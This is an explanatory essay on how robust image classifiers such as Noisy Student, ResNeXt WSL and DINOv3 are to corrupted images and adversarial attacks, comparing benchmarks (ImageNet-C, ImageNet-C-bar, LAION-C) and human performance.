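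They also tried to preserve the effective robustness by continuing to show a small network ImageNet pictures while fine-tuning it on CIFAR-10. This raised its final ImageNet accuracy from 39% to 63%, but it kept no more effective robustness. Adding harder examples toward the end did not work either. These failures make it harder to explain why Noisy Student finished above the line. It trained on labeled and unlabeled images together until a brief final fine-tuning on ImageNet alone. The combined training might be the reason, although a similar idea failed in the CIFAR-10 experiment, with a much smaller network and a different task.

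### Comparison with people

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared 52 models with people, whereas a fitted line compares models only with other models. In a darkened laboratory, 90 observers made 85,120 judgments on 17 sets of altered images, including sketches, silhouettes, rotated pictures and pictures with noise or low contrast. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a pattern that cut short further visual processing. The observer then chose among 16 categories, such as dog, chair or airplane.

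In the study by Geirhos and colleagues, Noisy Student beat the human observers on average accuracy by a large margin. The six BiT-M models also did much better than standard networks trained on ImageNet. The study did not include ResNeXt WSL, but two related Facebook models trained on 940 million images also did well. The researchers found that larger training sets helped more than newer network designs.

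The short viewing time was meant to make the comparison fair to networks that process an image in a single pass, and people might do better with a longer look. Noisy Student's training also included rotated images and images with altered contrast, and both changes are among the 17 sets. So its lead does not show that it generally recognizes images better than people do.

Geirhos and colleagues also checked whether models and people fail on the same pictures. Simple agreement is misleading here. If a person and a model are each right 95% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on 90.5% of the pictures. Error consistency corrects for this:

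$$\kappa = \frac{o - \hat{o}}{1 - \hat{o}},$$

where $o$ is the observed agreement and $\hat{o}$ the agreement expected by chance. If the person and the model agreed on 95% of the pictures, their error consistency would be $(0.95 - 0.905)/(1 - 0.905)$, or about 0.47.

Noisy Student did poorly by this measure. It made fewer mistakes than people, but its mistakes were different from theirs. CLIP, OpenAI's model trained on images and text, had a similar amount of data, and its errors were much closer to people's. BiT-M also improved on standard networks. The source of the labels may be one reason. CLIP learned from text people had written, while Noisy Student's labels trace back to a teacher trained on ImageNet and could have passed on that teacher's tendencies. But when Geirhos and colleagues used CLIP to relabel ImageNet and trained a ResNet-50 on the result, it was no more robust than a standard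 ResNet-50, so better labels alone were not enough.

In a reanalysis of these data, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, objected that averages over all the distortions mix easy conditions with hopeless ones. They ranked each of the 65 conditions by how far it lowered human performance:

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{l}_d - \bar{l}_{ud}}{s_{ud}},$$

where $\bar{l}_d$ and $\bar{l}_{ud}$ are the mean logits of people's accuracy on distorted and undistorted pictures, and $s_{ud}$ is the spread among people on the undistorted ones. In 11 conditions, people did not do reliably better than guessing. A model that wins there may be picking up traces that no person can see, and such wins could account for part of Noisy Student's lead.

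When Xu and colleagues compared models and people at matched difficulty, models trained on both images and text were the most consistently human-like, but no model came near the level at which people agree with one another. (The paper contradicts itself on whether convolutional networks or transformers are closer to people on moderately distorted pictures.)

### What produces effective robustness?

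Evidence from 2020 and 2021 suggests that effective robustness comes from training on data that differ from ImageNet, with the right labels or training method. Andreassen and colleagues found that effective robustness peaked during fine-tuning, and that the peak was generally higher when the pre-training data were larger and more varied. When they varied only the number of JFT images, the peak stopped rising at about 32 million, probably because they kept the length of training fixed. They also tested BiT-L without fine-tuning, by matching JFT's classes to ImageNet's. It had as much effective robustness as CLIP without fine-tuning, which suggests that CLIP's text training is less essential than it first seemed.

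*CNS-Bench* (2025) separates the effect of the training data from that of the training method. It tests classifiers on images in which a change such as snow or a cartoon style gradually grows stronger. For the same transformer design, pre-training on ImageNet-21k made the network more robust than training on ImageNet alone. Self-supervised pre-training, in which a network learns from unlabeled images, followed by fine-tuning, helped even more for the same data and model size. The paper suggests that extra data may help because the test images then differ less from those the model was trained on.

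Geirhos and colleagues found almost no benefit from self-supervised training in 2021, and traced the one clear improvement to the distortions used in training. Their self-supervised networks were all ResNet-50s, and most had only a simple classifier added on top, whereas the 2025 comparison fine-tuned a transformer. Either difference could explain the disagreement. The newer gains would count as effective robustness only if they exceeded what the networks' ordinary accuracy predicts, because a model can become more robust on snowy pictures simply by becoming a better classifier.

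## Do high ImageNet-C scores carry over to new corruptions and attacks?

ImageNet-C scores predict fairly well how a classifier will handle new corruptions, but they are a poor guide to how it will handle deliberate attacks. When 40 strong classifiers were compared in pairs, the one with the better ImageNet-C score also did better on a set of deliberately strange distortions about five times in six. The gains from training on altered images carried over less well, shrinking by between a third and seven eighths when the corruptions changed. Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models, which held the ImageNet-C record before Noisy Student, got nearly every image wrong under a thorough attack.

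### Which corruptions were already familiar?

Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted ImageNet-C to test how well classifiers handle corruptions they weren't trained on, as people handle a new Instagram filter. They discouraged training on the benchmark's 15 corruption types because a classifier trained on foggy pictures can improve on fog without improving on corrupted pictures in general.

As Xie and colleagues acknowledged, Noisy Student was trained on some similar distortions, since RandAugment's brightness and contrast changes overlap with two of ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions. RandAugment's sharpness changes match none of the 15 exactly, but softening a picture makes it look slightly blurred, so a strict count might also include the four kinds of blur, for a total of six.

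Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), at Facebook, showed in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* that counting shared operations can miss other similarities. They trained small networks on pictures blended with shifted or rotated copies of themselves, and tested them on motion blur. The networks had not trained on blur, but they did much better than an ordinary network because several overlaid, shifted copies look like a blur. Training with color changes did not help. AugMix blends images in this way, so networks trained with it had seen something similar to blur even though blur was left out of its list of operations.

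To measure such similarity, Mintun and colleagues ran images through a trained network and recorded how a transformation $t$ changes the network's internal features $\hat f$, on average over many images $x$:

$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\hat f(t(x)) - \hat f(x)\big].$$

The distance from a training method to a corruption is then the distance from the corruption's average effect to the closest transformation $a$ in a large sample $\mathbb{A}$ of the method's transformations:

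$$d = \min_{a \in \mathbb{A}} \big\| f(a) - \mathbb{E}_{c}[f(c)] \big\|.$$

Researchers trained networks with all 512 combinations of nine simple image operations. Networks tended to make fewer errors on a corruption when their training images were closer to the corrupted test images. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between this distance and the error rate was above 0.6. Brightness was an exception, at 0.27.

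The formula uses the closest transformation instead of the average one because even a small amount of relevant training helps a lot. A network trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur had low error on impulse noise until almost none of its training images contained that noise. In another experiment, training on about 100 AugMix transformations chosen for their similarity to the test worked better than training on the roughly five million that AugMix normally draws at random.

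### A second set of corruptions

Mintun and colleagues then built a test that common training distortions would not resemble. They made 30 new corruptions and kept the ten that lay farthest from ImageNet-C by a related measure of distance. These include plasma noise, concentric waves, sparkles and a checkerboard that hides parts of the picture. They set the severities so that an ordinary ResNet-50 would find the new set, ImageNet-C-bar, about as hard as ImageNet-C. Its average error was 58.1% on the old set and 57.7% on the new one. (These are plain error rates, without the division by AlexNet's errors.)

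The table shows how many points each training method took off those errors.

| Training method | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on ImageNet-C-bar | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | 3.1 | 2.0 | 65% |
| Stylized ImageNet | 5.7 | 1.9 | 33% |
| AugMix | 8.9 | 5.3 | 60% |
| Patch Gaussian | 8.8 | 1.1 | 13% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 17.1 | 9.4 | 55% |

Patch Gaussian, the record holder of June 2019, was as good as AugMix on ImageNet-C but lost seven eighths of its gain on the ten new corruptions. The broader methods kept more than half of theirs. Even these results may overstate how well the gains carry over, because one of the new corruptions resembles impulse noise and another resembles the empty areas that AutoAugment's shifts leave behind. Without those two, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have been within 0.2 points of the ordinary network, although AugMix would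 still have been about three points better.

Mintun and colleagues did not test RandAugment, but they did test AutoAugment, the most similar method in their table. Only about one point of AutoAugment's gain failed to carry over to new corruptions. This suggests that RandAugment has only a modest effect on how well Noisy Student's gain carries over, especially since the baseline network also used RandAugment.

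A small Noisy Student model, an EfficientNet-B0, had an error of 52.1% on ImageNet-C and 52.2% on the new set. The researchers took such steady results as a sign that the model's robustness does not come mainly from training on distorted images. But the ordinary EfficientNet-B0's error fell from 55.7% to 53.4%, so Noisy Student's advantage shrank from 3.6 points to 1.2. I would not read too much into this, since it is one pair of networks with about a hundredth of EfficientNet-L2's parameters, and the two may have trained with different distortions. Nobody has published the same comparison for EfficientNet-L2, whose gains were much larger.

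Facebook's smallest Instagram-trained model also had slightly higher error on the new set (39.2%, against 38.1%), but its error was still the lowest of the five models compared.

Mintun and colleagues recommended that researchers hold back a set of unfamiliar corruptions, just as they hold back test images. Some researchers now do this; *Suppress and Diversify* (2026), for example, reports results on ImageNet-C-bar and on 12 corruptions that account for a scene's depth, as well as on ImageNet-C.

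### Current scores

The best ImageNet-C scores have improved a good deal since Noisy Student. *DINOv3* (2025) introduced a seven-billion-parameter Meta model that learns from unlabeled images, and compared it with other large models. For each model, the researchers trained only a final layer on ImageNet, on top of the unchanged network. The table adds the two EfficientNet-L2 models for comparison.

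| Model | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet-C (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-L2, labeled images only | 85.5% | 42.5 |
| EfficientNet-L2 with Noisy Student | 88.4% | 28.3 |
| EVA-CLIP | 87.9% | 33.0 |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1% | 30.0 |
| DINOv2 | 87.3% | 24.1 |
| PE | 89.3% | 22.7 |
| DINOv3 | 88.4% | 19.6 |

The newer figures are presumably mean corruption errors (mCE). If DINOv3's 19.6 were a plain error rate, its mCE would be about 25, still better than Noisy Student's. DINOv3 has the same ImageNet accuracy as Noisy Student and an ImageNet-C score almost a third lower, so its advantage on corrupted images does not come from better ordinary accuracy. Noisy Student still beats EVA-CLIP, which has 18 billion parameters and was trained on web images and captions, but it might not if EVA-CLIP's whole network had also been trained on ImageNet.

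Small networks have improved too. *Activation-Free Backbones for Image Recognition* (2026) reports 42.5 for a network with 57 million parameters and 42.6 for an older one with 99 million. The plain EfficientNet-L2 reached the same score with 480 million parameters.

### Do web images already contain the corruptions?

Several of the newer models learned from enormous collections of web images, and the web is full of noisy, blurred and badly compressed pictures. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, argue that ImageNet-C therefore no longer tests such models on anything unfamiliar. They give three kinds of evidence, based on LAION, a family of public collections of captioned web images:

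- When they searched LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions, they easily found similar pictures.
- Models do well on ImageNet-C but vary widely on the six new distortions in their own test, LAION-C.
- By a standard measure of the distance between image collections, LAION is about 40 units from ImageNet-C and about 70 from LAION-C.

The search is the most direct evidence, but it doesn't show how common such pictures are. If large models learn the way Mintun's small networks did, a tiny share may be enough. The other two arguments are weaker. A test can be hard because it hides the object, even if it is no less familiar, and almost any heavy distortion would increase the measured distance.

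The same worry applies to the 2019 models. The Instagram dataset and JFT-300M, Google's private collection, must also have contained blurred and noisy photographs. Noisy Student's confidence filter probably removed many of the worst, but there is no published count of such photographs for either collection.

Li and colleagues designed distortions that would be rare even on the web:

- Mosaic replaces each tile of the picture with a small photograph of a similar color.
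- Glitched shifts parts of the picture sideways and separates its color channels.
- Vertical lines redraws the picture in short colored strokes.
- Geometric shapes covers it with 150 to 1,000 circles, squares and stars.
- Stickers covers it with 100 to 1,200 patches from other photographs.
- Luminance checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate squares.

LAION-C has 131,040 images, and each distortion has five intensities. At the strongest, either people or a mid-sized model can only guess. The classifier chooses among 16 broad categories, such as dog, boat or chair, so random guessing would score 6.25%. For comparison, 19 people saw distorted pictures for 2.5 seconds each and chose from the same categories.

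| | Average | Mosaic | Glitched | Vertical lines | Checkerboard | Shapes | Stickers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-G, the best model | 67.5% | 48.8% | 70.8% | 53.6% | 97.2% | 81.0% | 53.4% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 54.1% | 42.8% | 65.1% | 45.4% | 80.1% | 54.2% | 36.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 19.9% | 28.0% | 20.8% | 18.8% | 23.4% | 21.2% | 7.0% |
| Best person | 55.2% | 58.0% | 78.7% | 55.3% | 63.4% | 40.4% | 35.7% |
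| Average person | 47.0% | 50.8% | 71.0% | 43.6% | 53.1% | 34.3% | 29.1% |

The best model beat the best person on average, mostly because it did better on the checkerboard, shapes and stickers. Some of that success probably comes from the background. Stickers hide about two thirds of the object at the lowest intensity and more than 90% at the highest, and Li and colleagues think some models then identify the picture from the scenery around the object. People did better on mosaics and glitched pictures, where the whole image is scrambled.

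Training on web data did not guarantee a good score on LAION-C. Two mid-sized vision transformers had almost the same ImageNet accuracy, 85.4% and 85.5%, but the first, trained on two billion LAION images, scored 36.4% on LAION-C, while the second, trained on the much smaller ImageNet-21k, scored 47.1%. The second model also divides images into finer patches, which may have helped.

Li and colleagues also fine-tuned a large model on ImageNet pictures with the LAION-C distortions to check that the test was solvable. The model's accuracy rose from 57% to 88%, though their breakdown by intensity implies a starting point nearer 52%. The result also shows how much a model can gain from training on the test's own distortions.

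For the 40 models that scored at least 60% on ImageNet-C, the two tests had a Kendall rank correlation of 0.66, which means they put about 83% of pairs of models in the same order. So a high ImageNet-C score is still some evidence that a model can handle unfamiliar distortions. Li and colleagues conclude that the best models have become substantially better at handling unexpected images, rather than merely having seen more of the old corruptions.

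Other researchers have begun to use LAION-C as a hard test. *Back to Source* (2026), a paper on models that adapt while in use, applies all six distortions. However, it draws the mosaic tiles and stickers from 5,000 photographs instead of 50,000, so its scores may not be strictly comparable with other LAION-C scores.

Artificial corruptions can also help predict failures under real-world conditions. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied photographs that a camera had recaptured from a screen or a print. It used 44 classifiers' responses to artificial corruptions to pick the 20% of images most likely to fail. Under mild conditions, these included 67% of the failures on screen and 45% of those in print. That was about nine points more than the 58% and 36% found by picking the images on which a classifier had been least confident.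 These results concern which images will fail, and a test that helps predict this may still be a poor way to rank models.

### Deliberate attacks

In an attack, software uses the classifier's own gradients to find a small change that makes it fail. The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, takes a single step. It changes every pixel value by the same amount $\epsilon$, up or down, in whichever direction increases the loss $\ell$:

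$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(x, y)\big).$$

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recalculates the gradient each time. After each step, the operation $\Pi$ brings any pixel that has changed by more than $\epsilon$ back within the limit:

$$x_{k+1} = \Pi\big(x_k + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \ell(x_k, y))\big).$$

Noisy Student raised EfficientNet-L2's accuracy under FGSM attacks by 11 points at $\epsilon = 2$, presumably on the usual scale of 0 to 255, and by more at larger values of $\epsilon$. Under a ten-step PGD attack at $\epsilon = 16$, accuracy rose only from 1.1% to 4.4%. Xie and colleagues cautioned against comparing these results with earlier work because they used 800-pixel images. Such an image has almost 13 times as many values as a 224-pixel one, so an attacker has more values to change.

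Orhan ran longer attacks on Facebook's models. He limited the changes to 6% of the image's largest value, which is close to Noisy Student's limit of 16. For the transferred attack in the table, he used images he had altered to fool a different network, a ResNeXt-50.

| Model | No attack | Transferred attack | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-101, ImageNet only | 79.3% | 69.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
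| ResNeXt WSL, width 8 | 82.2% | 78.3% | 34.4% | 0.1% |
| ResNeXt WSL, width 16 | 84.2% | 80.7% | 40.7% | 0.3% |
| ResNeXt WSL, width 32 | 85.1% | 82.0% | 30.6% | 0.1% |
| ResNeXt WSL, width 48 | 85.4% | 82.6% | 29.7% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-152 trained against attacks | 65.3% | – | 55.7% | 47.9% |

The Instagram-trained models looked surprisingly robust after ten attack steps, but after fifty they were almost as vulnerable as the ordinary network, so the ten-step attack had been too short to expose their weakness. The largest model had the best ImageNet-C score of the four but the worst result after ten steps. Noisy Student's 4.4% also comes from a ten-step attack, and a longer one would probably have lowered it further.

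The last model in the table was trained on attacked images. It kept most of its accuracy under attack but made many more mistakes on ordinary photographs. This trade-off has since become smaller. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) lists a network that gets 79.1% of ordinary images right and 53.1% under AutoAttack, a demanding combination of attacks. Those attacks could change each pixel value by at most 4 on the 255-point scale, a much stricter limit than Orhan's.

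### Why the two kinds of robustness can separate

ImageNet-C measures average performance over corruptions chosen without regard to the classifier, while attacks test the worst case. A simple model shows how much the two can differ. Suppose the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat near an image and lies at distance $D$ from it. Random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ changes each of the image's $n$ values, so the total change has length about $\sigma\sqrt{n}$. For a 224×224 color image, $n$ is 150,528 and the length is about $388\sigma$.

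Nearly all of that change is harmless, because it runs parallel to the boundary. The part that points toward the boundary has a standard deviation of only $\sigma$, so the error rate under noise is

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{D}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If noise causes an error 1% of the time, $D$ is $2.33\sigma$. An attacker who knows the right direction needs a change of only that length, less than a hundredth of the length of the noise. A classifier can therefore be right on 99% of noisy pictures and still fail on a far smaller change.

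According to Orhan's summary, Justin Gilmer and colleagues argued in 2019 that models fail on corruptions and attacks because of the same sensitivity to changes in the image. Corruptions show the average effect of this sensitivity and attacks show the worst effect, so a model that improves on one should generally improve on the other. Orhan considered his ten-step results consistent with this argument.

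The simple model also supports their view, since both kinds of error depend on the same distance $D$. But it suggests that a large improvement under noise brings only a small one against attacks. Cutting the error under noise from 1% to 0.1% requires moving the boundary only a third farther away, from $2.33\sigma$ to $3.09\sigma$. An attack that is allowed a large perturbation would succeed at either distance. Real boundaries curve, and fog and blur are not random noise, so these figures illustrate the argument but don't predict any particular network's results.

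Other experiments also point to a connection between defending against attacks and handling ordinary image changes. Training on attacked images with AdvProp improved ImageNet-C scores. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested adversarial logit pairing, a defense against attacks. Other researchers had already broken it, but it still made a network's top prediction change about 41% less often on a small-image version of ImageNet-P.

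Orhan's fifty-step results don't settle the disagreement, because every ordinary and Instagram-trained model scored near zero, which hides any difference between them. A better test would measure the smallest change that fools each model. If fooling the Instagram-trained models consistently took a somewhat larger change than fooling the ordinary ResNeXt-101, that would support the single-sensitivity view. If it took no larger a change, their gains on ImageNet-C would have come from something that doesn't protect against attacks.
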